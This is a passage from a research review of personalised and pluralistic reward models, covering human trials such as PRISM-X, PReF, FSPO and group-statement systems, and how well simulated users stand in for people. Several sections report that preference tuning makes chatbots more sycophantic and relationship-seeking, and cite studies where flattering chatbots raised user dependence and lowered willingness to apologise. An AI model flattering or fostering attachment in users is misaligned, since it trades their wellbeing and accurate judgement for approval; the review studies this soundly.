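This is unsurprising, because DPO is designed to make a policy write what people approve of. If developers keep training the policy on new ratings of its answers, the same traits can grow with each round. A more accurate personalised reward model wouldn't prevent this, because it would correctly predict when someone prefers flattering answers and push the policy towards flattery.

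### When a preferred answer serves people badly

Two other experiments suggest why a high rating after a short conversation may be a poor guide to what is good for someone. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either readily endorsed their actions or did not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The study measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

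The appeal of a friendly chatbot can also fade. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B to make it more or less relationship-seeking (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Each of 2,028 British adults talked to a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but four points more engaging by the twentieth.

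Attachment, however, increased over the month. People became sadder when conversations ended, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, which also made them more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet people did not find these versions more helpful, and after a month those who had used them had no better emotional and social health than those who had used the colder ones.

PRISM-X participants judged each policy after a few minutes, when these traits are most appealing, so the tuned policies' lead might well have been smaller after a month. However, neither of the other experiments tested the PRISM-X policies, and sycophancy rose by only about half a point out of ten, so any harm from it may be slight. Even the strongest evidence in this field, a blind judgement by the person the policy is meant for, measures only what that person likes at the time.

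### Why prompting did badly

The prompted policy came last, which seems to conflict with Rezk and colleagues' results on Pref-LaMP. There, prompting the largest policy with an author's relevant past choices worked better than any reward model.

Differences between the four versions of the prompted policy explain part of its poor result. People rated the 70B versions six points lower than the 8B ones. If about half the participants got each model size, the prompted 8B policy scored only about half a point below the untuned one, while the prompted 70B policy scored more than six points below it. Describing the user to the same 8B model therefore changed almost nothing, and the larger model accounted for most of the deficit. This is odd because the larger model is more capable. It may have kept more strictly to the word limit and lost points for brevity, but that is a guess.

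The fuller descriptions did not clearly improve on the demographic ones. Their ratings differed by less than a point once the analysis accounts for model size, so the participants' own instructions were of little use to these policies. A footnote in the paper gives average ratings of 59 and 52 for the two kinds of description, but that gap doesn't fit the detailed results and looks more like the one between the two model sizes.

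One reason may be that the profiles contained little specific to each person. In Kirk and colleagues' example, GPT-4o describes a retired man who likes factual, well-structured and neutral answers, which most PRISM participants also wanted. It adds that he tends to reject overly verbose answers. A policy that follows such a profile will write less, but participants preferred policies that wrote more.

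Pref-LaMP differs from PRISM-X in several ways that favour prompting. Its prompts included examples of the person's past choices, which can show habits that a description leaves out. It measured word overlap, which favours prompts with examples from an author's earlier papers. It also compared prompting with small reward models, not with a policy tuned on people's preferences. The two results are compatible if relevant examples help a policy imitate someone's writing, but a general description of a person does little to help it please them in conversation. PRISM-X didn't test a prompt with past examples, so it can't show whether one would have beaten P-DPO.

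More information about the user didn't help in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues either. Participants whose chatbot had access to their earlier conversations rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without access, but they didn't find it any more engaging, likeable or helpful.

Commercial chatbots usually personalise through the prompt, with much stronger models and more carefully designed instructions. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better there, and describe their own prompted versions as an uncompetitive baseline. When used, the personalised policy needs only ten tokens for its embedding, compared with about 175 for a demographic description and 581 for a full profile, but it first has to learn the embedding from the person's ratings.

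### Why personal tuning added so little

Kirk and colleagues suggest two explanations for the small gap between the tuned policies. The first is that people want much the same things from a chatbot. The pooled policy showed no sign that training on a diverse population with conflicting preferences had made it mediocre for everyone. The experiment can't measure any such effect precisely, since it had no policy tuned on a more uniform group for comparison.

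The second explanation is that people may have asked the same kinds of question as two years earlier, so the pooled policy already fitted them to some extent. If so, the personalised policy's advantage should have been larger on emotional wellbeing, a subject that PRISM didn't set. The detailed results allow a rough check, again using ratings relative to the untuned policy.

| Subject | Personalised | Pooled | Gap |
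|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | +3.7 | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| Values | +6.7 | +4.9 | +1.8 |
| Controversial | +7.5 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Emotional wellbeing | +5.3 | +3.7 | +1.6 |

The gap on emotional wellbeing was close to the average for the other three subjects, so it doesn't support the second explanation. Personalisation seems to have helped most on controversial subjects, where people disagree, and not at all when people could talk about whatever they liked. This would make sense if most ordinary requests have answers that suit everyone. But each gap has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, and the differences between subjects are not statistically significant.

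A third possibility is that PRISM contains too little information about each person. The small advantage in people's ratings is consistent with the small gains in predicting PRISM choices. The advantage of 1.46 points is about 0.07 standard deviations of a typical person's ratings, close to the 0.05 that the earlier best-of-16 calculation gives for one extra percentage point of accuracy. The methods differ, so only the rough sizes can be compared.

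Changing tastes are a less likely explanation. When participants saw the instructions for an ideal AI that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Just under half edited them when invited to, mostly in small ways. However, participants had become much more experienced with language models. The share who used them every day rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. Someone's ratings from their first few conversations with a chatbot may not reflect what they like after using one daily, even if their general principles are the same.

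### Which kinds of personalisation people accept

Lack of demand doesn't explain the result either. The share of participants whose written instructions asked for guidance suited to the individual rose from 42% to 50% between the two studies. Participants also rated six ways of personalising an AI on usefulness, comfort and their sense of control. The average scores out of 100 were:

| Source of personalisation | Average acceptability |
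|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Physical reactions, such as facial expressions, seen by a camera | 36 |

People prefer methods that let them state their preferences deliberately. P-DPO and most personalised reward models do well by this standard because they learn from ratings or choices. Written instructions were the highest-rated source of preference information, but the fuller prompts that included them brought no measurable benefit. Chat history scored well for usefulness but lower for comfort and control.

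### How far the result extends

About a third of the original participants came back. They resemble the full PRISM sample in age, gender and ethnicity, but people who volunteer for a second study of chatbots may be more interested in chatbots than those who don't. Participants compared four policies at once, in short conversations with short answers, which left little room for the policies to differ in depth or structure.

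The policies were built on an 8B model, far smaller than the models behind popular chatbots. A stronger model might make better use of a personal embedding. It might also start out closer to what people generally like, so pooled tuning would add less.

PRISM-X's main limitation as evidence about pluralistic reward models is that it didn't include a separate one. Such a model might have produced a larger gap or no gap.

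The experiment also lacked a policy that used somebody else's embedding, so we can't tell whether the personalised policy's small lead of 1.46 points came from fitting the individual or from some other effect of training with embeddings, such as the extra parameters. If people had rated a stranger's version as highly as their own, personal taste would not have explained the lead.

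## Other evaluations with people: personalised answers, group statements and value differences

In two small trials, people preferred answers personalised with PReF or FSPO to unpersonalised ones about two-thirds of the time. Neither trial included a pooled policy, which accounted for most of the gain in PRISM-X. The best human evidence that a separate reward model helps comes from a different task, writing a statement that a whole group can accept.

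### PReF's volunteer trial

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, using the base reward functions it had learned from the simulated Attributes users. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard or MIT, mostly in science and engineering. (A chart in the paper's appendix shows only 25.) Each volunteer saw 30 prompts with two answers each and picked the better answer or neither. The researchers used the first 15 choices to fit the volunteer's weights and the last 15 as the test, but the volunteers didn't know this.

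The test compared GPT-4o's default answer with a personalised version of it. The personalised version won 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they used a form of best-of-N. They had GPT-4o revise its default answer many times, each time following two randomly chosen traits, such as formal and enthusiastic. They then used the volunteer's fitted reward to pick one revision. They started from the default answer to keep other differences between it and the chosen revision small.

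This design leaves the cause of the win unclear, because the personalised answer had a second draft and a selection step that the default answer lacked. A second draft may be better for anyone. Most of these volunteers may also have liked the same traits, in which case one set of weights would have suited them all. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a pooled reward model on simulated users, but not in this trial. They could easily have done so by using a pooled model, or another volunteer's weights, to select from the same revisions. Any remaining advantage for the volunteer's own weights would then have been due to personal taste.

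The volunteers evidently differed a lot in how much they liked the personalised answers. Some chose them almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The reported margin of error is more than twice the 4.5 points or so expected if all 420 test choices were independent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their few style traits left out whatever the indifferent group cared about. The enthusiastic group may also simply have liked revised answers.

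### FSPO: from synthetic preferences to real users

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation), fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to answer a new question in a way that suits a particular user, given several of that user's past choices in the prompt. They trained it with IPO, a close relative of DPO that targets a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one. The resulting policy has no separate reward model but contains an implicit one, as a P-DPO policy does. It can adapt to a new user from a handful of choices without further training, unlike P-DPO.

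The training preferences came from 1,500 synthetic personas that varied in age, gender and location. Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o to make the personas more consistent. When a persona's description didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description that would lead to the same choice next time. Before this step, the simulated choices were about as random as a 66/34 split, and afterwards about as random as a 97/3 split.

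For the human trial, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, evenly split by gender and continent. Participants first compared nine pairs of answers to give FSPO examples, then compared its answers with a baseline's on 11 new questions. These were questions people might ask a friend, such as about travel or films, and avoided politics and values.

| | Simulated users | Real people |
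|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4o, given the persona | The participants themselves |
| FSPO against the untuned model | 82.6% | 68.2% |
| Pooled IPO against the untuned model | 72.4% | Not tested |
| Untuned model with the user's examples in its prompt, against the same model without them | 63.2% | Not tested |
| FSPO against a model trained to imitate the varied answers in the synthetic data | Not reported | 72.3% |

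FSPO's win rate over the untuned model was 14 points lower with people than with simulated users, and lower than pooled tuning alone achieved in the simulation. The human result could therefore come entirely from tuning on what people generally like. In the simulation, pooled tuning supplied 22 of the 33 points by which FSPO exceeded an even split. This share, about two thirds, is similar to the one in PRISM-X.

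FSPO's advantage over pooled tuning also depended on having enough of a user's past choices. With simulated users, its win rate was 65.7% with one past choice, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. With four, it did no better than the pooled policy, even though the simulated users were almost perfectly consistent. Real people choose less consistently, so nine of their choices probably provide less information than eight simulated ones.

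Length is unlikely to explain FSPO's win, which is an advantage of this evaluation over PRISM-X. Singh and colleagues told the untuned model to answer in about 250 words of plain paragraphs, to match FSPO, and made sure that paired answers offered the same number of viewpoints. These controls make the test less natural, since real chatbots differ in length, format and number of viewpoints.

Singh and colleagues report human win rates of 68.2 ± 1.93 and 72.3 ± 1.34, but the ± values are probably not 95% margins. Fifty people judging 11 questions make 550 comparisons, for which the standard error alone is about two points. If the comparisons were split evenly between the two baselines, each 95% margin would be at least five points, and both win rates would still be clearly above 50%.

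Singh and colleagues also report that FSPO predicted held-out choices in PRISM with 82.8% accuracy, against 61.7% for pooled IPO. The 21-point lead is about twice LoRe's disputed lead, and the score is above the likely ceiling of 70–80%. One possible cause is overlap between the examples and the test. PRISM pairs from the same turn share answers, so if the prompt shows that a user rated A above B and B above C, the model can infer that the user rated A above C without modelling the user's taste. Singh and colleagues describe the test only briefly and don't say whether they kept such pairs apart.

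The more recent *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tested its system on students played by language models, with no human trial. The system selects one of six tutoring styles and learns from one choice per question. Two of the researchers judged 204 pairs of answers, but they were guessing which answer a described student would like, so their judgements test the simulated students rather than the personalisation.

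### Statements that a group can accept

Personalised answers can differ from user to user, but a group statement has to be the same for everyone. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system that looks for such statements by predicting each person's reaction separately. Participants in the UK, in groups of four or five, considered political questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Across training and evaluation, 3,211 people took part. The system works as follows:

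1. Each participant writes a short opinion.
2. A 70-billion-parameter language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model reads the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how much that participant would agree. It repeats this for every participant and every candidate.
4. A formula combines the predictions for each candidate into a single score for the group.
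5. The group sees the candidate with the highest score.

This is best-of-16 with a reward model personalised by each participant's written opinion, where other methods use weights or embeddings. A new participant therefore only has to write a paragraph.

The formula in step 4 comes from welfare economics. If u_1 to u_n are the predicted levels of agreement, the group's score is

W = [(1/n) Σ_i u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

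where α sets how much the formula cares about inequality. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average, and as α grows it approaches the score of the least satisfied person. (At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean takes its place.) Suppose three people would give one statement 6, 6 and 2, and another statement 4.5 each. The first has the higher average, 4.67 against 4.5. The second wins if the aim is to help the least satisfied person, and also under the geometric mean, by 4.5 to 4.16.

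Bakker and colleagues used the average in their main tests. Participants rated their agreement with statements from several systems on a seven-point scale, and the full system beat a prompted version of the same language model more than 70% of the time. But the full system also had a reward model and a language model fine-tuned on statements that earlier participants had rated as well written, while the prompted version had only its prompt.

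An ablation (a test with one component removed) separates the effect of fine-tuning from that of selection by the reward model. The same fine-tuned model wrote a single statement, with no reward model to choose among drafts. The next table shows how much each step raised the odds of a higher agreement rating, calculated from the regression coefficients.

| Step added | Topics like those in training (530 people) | New topics (267 people) |
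|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the writer | 49% | 42% |
| Choosing the best of 16 statements with the reward model | 13% | 30% |

The reward model's contribution is statistically significant on both sets of topics, with 95% intervals of about 3% to 24% and 13% to 49%. Bakker and colleagues say it is similar in size to the benefit of using the 70-billion-parameter model instead of a 1.4-billion-parameter one, a comparison the larger model won 59% of the time. This is good evidence that a reward model trained on people's judgements can improve what people read.

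This result is weaker evidence that the reward model has to be personalised. A pooled reward model, which scores statements without reading anyone's opinion, might also have picked better statements than a single random draft. Participants rated the selected statements higher for quality as well as agreement, so part of the gain may come from better writing. Testing a pooled model on the same 16 candidates would have shown whether personalisation was needed.

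Another test shows that the system as a whole responds to individual opinions. For some statements, the researchers secretly left out one or two of the five opinions. The people left out rated their agreement with the result 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale than those included (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73), but both groups rated its quality about the same. A statement that simply pleased everyone would not produce this gap. Both the writer and the reward model use the opinions, though, so either could have caused it. Repeating the test without the reward model would show how much each contributes.

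The rule for combining the predictions made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues compared statements chosen by the average, the geometric mean and the least satisfied person's score. The confidence interval excluded chance in only one comparison, where statements chosen by the average were better for the least satisfied person than statements chosen for that purpose. They had expected the opposite. They think maximising the average already helps dissenters. The 16 candidates may also have been so alike that the rules usually led to the same choice, or the predictions may have been too noisy to identify who would be least satisfied. Researchers who want to protect minorities, as in MaxMin-RLHF, can't assume that changing the rule will change the outcome.

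Bakker and colleagues also had each participant rate three statements from the system and the opinions written by the other members of their group. The participant's favourite statement beat their favourite opinion 65% of the time (61% to 69%), and 59.5% of the time on new topics. This is a fairly easy baseline, since people hadn't written their opinions to win over the group. A more practical measure is how often the system found agreement when a group started out split on a question. In 41% of these cases, at least one of its statements won some degree of agreement from everyone.

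These results appear to describe the more consistent participants. Everyone rated each statement twice, and the researchers excluded the 31% of people in the evaluations whose two sets of ratings matched too poorly. This filter removes careless answers, but probably also some people with unsettled opinions, who would be the hardest for a reward model to predict.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a later system from the same laboratory, Google DeepMind. The system's reward model predicts how each participant would rank the candidate statements. The system then combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write and select a revised one.

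The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators' statements are a harder baseline than individual opinions, because the mediators were also trying to write something the group would endorse. But the comparison tests the model that writes the statements, the reward model and the voting rule together, so it doesn't measure how much predicting each person's ranking contributed.

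### Whose ratings train the model

Value differences can also affect a policy earlier, through the choice of who rates the training data. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to gender-related prompts and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive.

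Men rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. People within each group also disagreed widely. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for each group's toxicity ratings, so a model trained on one group's ratings still averages over a lot of disagreement.

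Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate policies on equal amounts of data from different groups, and repeated this with seven language models. The differences were small but consistent. Policies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

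GPT-4o-mini scored the policies' answers, after a check in which it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. None of the 1,095 participants judged the answers. The scores show that the choice of raters changed the policies, but not whether the policies served any group better. A policy trained on Black participants' ratings may get a lower emotional awareness score from GPT-4o-mini and still suit Black users better. Testing this would require each group to compare the policy trained on its own ratings with the one trained on another group's.

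The method of handling disagreement between raters had a larger effect. About three people rated each answer, and Ali and colleagues compared five ways of using their ratings.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity from the untuned model |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating only | −0.146 |
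| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. Their results suggest that majority voting does some harm, but averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average also merges the minority's view into a single number. The methods also differ in how much data they use. People disagreed about 85% of the answers, so requiring unanimity discards most of the dataset, while keeping every rating gives about three times as many examples as keeping one per answer. The safest conclusion is that discarding ratings does harm. Whether it helps to represent the people who gave the ratings is a separate question, and lower toxicity is a poor test of it because most people want less toxic answers.

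*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a small study in Malaysia, raises a related problem with forced choices. Its 20 participants marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three people who judged them. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and at that rate chance alone would produce about the same result, so it reveals little about cultural differences. It does show that people whose preferred answer loses a comparison may still find the winning answer acceptable, and a win rate doesn't measure how much they mind.

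### What each comparison isolates

None of these studies had people compare a policy that uses a pluralistic reward model with the same policy using a pooled one.

| Study | Judge | Comparison | Result | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 volunteers | Personalised revision against GPT-4o's default | 67% win rate | Revision, selection and personal weights together |
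| Singh and colleagues | 50 Prolific participants | FSPO against the untuned model | 68% win rate | Preference tuning and the user's examples together |
| Bakker and colleagues, ablation | 797 participants | Best of 16 statements against a single statement | Odds of a higher rating up 13% or 30% | Selection by a reward model, whether for personal fit or general quality |
| Bakker and colleagues, omitted opinions | Participants in groups of five | People included against people left out | 0.47 points more agreement | Use of individual opinions by the writer and reward model together |
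| Bakker and colleagues, combining rules | Participants | Average, geometric mean and least satisfied person | No reliable difference | The rule for combining predictions |
| Tessler, Bakker and colleagues | Participants | Habermas Machine against human mediators | 56% win rate | The whole system |
| Ali and colleagues, choice of raters | GPT-4o-mini | One group's ratings against another's | Differences of 0.035 to 0.049 | Who supplied the ratings |
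| Ali and colleagues, disagreement | GPT-4o-mini | Every rating against the majority rating | Toxicity 0.084 lower | The treatment of disagreement, mixed with the amount of data |

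## Whether simulated users give the same answer as people

Kirk and colleagues repeated PRISM-X with GPT-4o playing each participant to check whether simulated users can stand in for people. The simulation came close to the participants' average ranking of the four policies but was poor at identifying which policy a particular person preferred.

### Repeating PRISM-X with GPT-4o

GPT-4o received each participant's demographic details, written instructions for an ideal AI and description of their values, then did one of two tasks.

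In the transcript condition, the simulated user read the four conversations that the participant had held in one round and ranked the policies on the participant's behalf. In the conversation condition, it received only the round's subject, such as emotional wellbeing. It then held its own conversations with all four policies, for as many turns as the participant had, and ranked them. The second condition is closer to how researchers normally use simulated users, since they rarely have human transcripts to show them.

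The comparison with people covers 1,855 rounds from 497 participants.

| | Transcript condition | Conversation condition | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's average ranking | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Kendall's τ with the individual's ranking | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Individual's favourite identified | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

### A good match on average

The correlations compare the "worth" of each policy, which a statistical model calculates from all the rankings. A policy with twice the worth of another ranks above it two times in three. In the conversation condition, the order was the same as with people: personalised, pooled, untuned, prompted. In the transcript condition, the pooled policy came first, reversing the small advantage of personalisation.

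The correlation can be 0.99 despite that reversal because it mostly reflects the large gap between the two tuned policies and the other two. The typical error in a policy's worth was 0.010 in the transcript condition and 0.012 in the conversation condition. The top two policies were only about 0.01 to 0.02 apart in the human rankings, assuming the four worths add up to 1, as is usual. The simulation was therefore precise enough to show that tuning helped, but not whether personalising it helped.

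Kirk and colleagues also tried starting the simulated conversations with the participant's real opening message. This didn't improve the individual predictions, and it made the untuned and prompted policies switch places in the average ranking.

### A poor match for individuals

Four policies make six pairs, and τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.22 means that GPT-4o and the participant agreed on 61% of pairs, and 0.11 means about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

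People's rankings agreed with their own ratings on about 79% of pairs, but they gave the two only minutes apart. They would probably agree with themselves less after a few days, so the simulation may be somewhat closer to the limit set by people's own consistency than these figures suggest.

Still, someone who knew nothing about the individual participants could have done about as well. The odds from the human rankings imply that the personalised policy was the favourite in about 33% of rounds, so always naming that policy would have matched the conversation condition's 32.3%. Predicting the average order for everyone would have given a τ of about 0.18, between the two conditions' values. The transcript condition identified more favourites, but perhaps only because a transcript shows when a policy has given a bad answer. Running this condition with another participant's profile would have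 shown whether the profile helped.

For personalised models, individual results matter more than the average. In the earlier 60/40 example, a simulator that picked A for a random 60% of people would reproduce the split exactly but match only 52% of individuals' choices. A developer could use it to find the more popular answer, but not to check whether each person got the answer they wanted. Giving each person that answer is the only advantage a personalised policy is meant to have over a pooled one.

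Poor individual fidelity can hide a real gain. Suppose people prefer the personalised policy to the pooled one 60% of the time because it fits them better. If a simulator reproduces each choice with probability 0.61, and its errors have nothing to do with which policy is personalised, it will prefer the personalised policy in

0.61 × 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.40 = 52%

of comparisons. The ten-point lead over an even split shrinks to about two points, and detecting it would take roughly 20 times as many judgements.

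In this study, the simulated users matched individual people poorly but did not uniformly inflate gains. In the transcript condition, the personalised policy lost its small lead. The prompted policy was the most likely to gain an unfair advantage, because its descriptions of participants overlapped with GPT-4o's, yet it came last in both main conditions. Simulated users did inflate gains elsewhere. FSPO's win rate was higher with them than with people, but they were invented personas like the ones in its training data.

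### Position, topics and agreeableness

Part of the individual error came from the order in which GPT-4o saw the policies. Although instructed to ignore the order, it ranked the first policy best in 44.9% of rounds and the last in 7.2% in the conversation condition. In the transcript condition the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. People had only a slight bias towards the last policy, which they ranked best 28.6% of the time.

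Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias largely cancels out in the averages, although it still distorts individual rankings. In a study with a fixed order, a policy's position could affect its ranking more than its quality does.

Like the participants, GPT-4o favored longer, more specific and more sycophantic answers, which probably explains why the averages matched so well. Kirk and colleagues report that sycophancy had an equally strong effect on both, but their detailed results show a slightly stronger effect on GPT-4o in the conversation condition after accounting for length.

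The simulated and real conversations were much less alike. Simulated users kept returning to familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people raised abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict or news from after GPT-4o's training. Simulated users also resembled one another far more than real people did. The difference in variety was above 0.90 for every subject, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely separate distributions). It was largest for emotional wellbeing, where real people's conversations varied most.

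An automated grader, GPT-5.4, scored the users' messages from 1 to 10.

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy towards the chatbot | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Disclosing values and experiences | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating details from their own profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |

A simulated user that recites its profile reveals its preferences to every policy, which could reduce a personalised policy's advantage over an unpersonalised one. The policies' answers also scored higher with simulated users than with people, by 1.25 points for opinionatedness, 0.85 for specificity and 0.41 for sycophancy.

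The tuned policies also tended to reply more sycophantically to more flattering messages when the users were people, but less sycophantically when the users were simulated. A developer using this simulation to check for escalating flattery could have missed it.

### Automated judges of personalised answers

Many studies skip the conversation and simply ask a language model which answer a described person would prefer. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, were among the first to check such judgements against the person's own. They gave GPT-4 a PRISM participant's demographic profile and two answers, after removing near-ties and refusals. It picked the participant's choice 72.8% of the time. With no profile at all, accuracy was still 68.5%, so most of the judge's success came from recognising answers that people in general prefer. (The paper is unclear about which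 model produced the second figure.)

Dong and colleagues proposed using only the judgements that the model marks as confident. GPT-4 was right in 108 of 120 such cases (90%), but these made up only 12% of the total. It did almost as well when given only the person's religion, with 81 right out of 92 (88%). Its confident judgements therefore seem to be about pairs where one answer is plainly better, and those pairs are the least useful for testing personalisation.

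People given only a profile also struggle to guess what someone else thinks. On survey questions, GPT-4 predicted a respondent's answer correctly 62.3% of the time, and the majority view of three human annotators was correct 63.3% of the time. Agreement with outside annotators, like those who checked PERSONA's role-playing, is therefore weak evidence that a personalised judge is accurate.

Stronger models still have this problem. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used conversations from real chatbot users. A language model extracted statements about each user, such as "user is a Java developer", and three annotators decided which ones were relevant to a new prompt. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered the prompt with and without those details. The annotators rated their preference between the two answers from 1 to 5,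 where 3 was neutral and higher scores favoured the personalised answer.

The human raters judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than the generic ones. Their average rating was 3.18, while the five model judges gave averages between 3.41 and 4.02. The correlation between the models' ratings and the human ones was only 0.11 to 0.38. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings correlated best with the human ones but were also the most inflated, so a judge can be relatively good at ranking answers and still greatly overstate how much personalisation helps.

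Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the human ratings, but these reached a correlation of only about 0.3. Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the annotators, whose ratings correlated with one another at 0.325. Disagreement doesn't explain all of it, because by a standard formula for averaged ratings, a perfect predictor of the annotators' shared opinion would reach roughly 0.77. The result shows that this kind of judgement is hard to learn. But the reward models were small, had few ratings to learn from and were not personalised, so the result doesn't show that a pluralistic reward model would do equally badly.

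The annotators judged answers that the models had personalised for someone else. The experiment therefore shows that automated judges differ from outside readers, but it did not measure what the users themselves would have preferred.

The scores are inflated partly because some judges reward an answer for mentioning the user's details. Several open-weight models gave higher ratings to answers with phrases like "given your interest in machine learning", while such phrases hardly affected the annotators' ratings. Models that wrote these phrases more often also tended to reward them more as judges. A developer who uses the same model to write and judge answers may therefore be measuring its tendency to use and reward such phrases.

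### Whether trained simulators close the gap

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o with a profile in its prompt is a common but basic way to simulate users. Several groups have since trained models specifically to imitate users, and these models have become better at sounding like people.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate PRISM participants, using messages they had written. A language-model judge compared each imitation with the participant's real message, and the simulator earned more reward the more alike they looked. Human judges who saw some of the participant's earlier messages picked the imitation as the real message 57% of the time. This is a large advance on GPT-4o's stilted messages in PRISM-X. But a rate above 50% means that the imitations looked more authentic than the real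 messages, so a simulator can seem human without matching a particular person. The tests did not cover which answers the participants would prefer.

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tries to match the content of a user's replies as well as their style, by training a model to infer the user's stance, emotions and values before writing as that user. The model beat the best alternatives by an average of 16.3%, but its average score for agreement with the real replies was only 13.2, apparently out of 100. In a live test, 111 people replied to a Reddit post and compared their reply with three simulated ones. They judged 55.9% of HumanLM's replies mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative.

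A different approach is to keep the simulator and improve the description it receives. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to read a conversation and describe the user's task and behaviour. Another model then used the description to re-enact the conversation. A language-model judge scored how closely the simulated user matched the real one on a scale from 1 to 10. The average score was 4.95 with UserRepGen-4B's descriptions and 3.90 with GPT-5.5's.

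Even 4.95 is modest, given that the description came from the same conversation the simulator was re-enacting. A harder test used a description from a different conversation by the same user, which worked only slightly better than a description of a stranger. Much of the benefit came from having any realistic description of a user's behaviour, which makes a simulator more like people in general but not more like the particular person being simulated.

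Examples of what a user has written or chosen can also make simulators more realistic. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that giving simulators a user's past messages made their wording more realistic for 11 of 12 models, but made their feedback to the chatbot more realistic for only 3 of 10. *DRACULA* (2026) studied preferences more directly by testing whether language models could predict which actions real users would select for an AI research assistant. The models struggled at first, and giving them the users' past selections helped more than any other change. A simulator that sees past choices may therefore be a better stand-in for a user than one that sees a profile, though it would still need to be tested on choices between policies.

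None of these studies repeated PRISM-X's hardest test, predicting how each person would rank a personalised policy against a pooled one. The newer simulators are closer to real users in style than earlier ones were, but nobody has shown that they match individual users' preferences.

### Uses that the evidence supports

Simulated users are suitable for a first screening of policies that differ a lot. In PRISM-X, they correctly separated the tuned policies from the others, which could save a developer from paying people to test a weak candidate. But this was one experiment with four policies, and the result depended on randomising their order. Simulations can also help find faults that a developer can check directly, such as a policy losing track of a conversation or ignoring an explicit request.

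Simulated users cannot yet replace people in deciding whether a personalised policy beats a pooled one by a few points, or which individuals benefit. GPT-4o's conversations were also not a sound basis for testing emotional support or the growth of flattery, the areas where simulated users behaved least like people.

Using several simulators doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and checking whether they agree can't reveal a shared error. Much of the shared error was the same for every country, so it cancelled out in comparisons between two countries. Even so, 63.7% of the comparisons precise enough to judge were wrong by more than ten percentage points.

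Comparing two policies may cancel the simulator's bias in the same way, but only if the bias affects both policies equally. A bias toward long answers won't cancel if one policy writes longer answers than the other.

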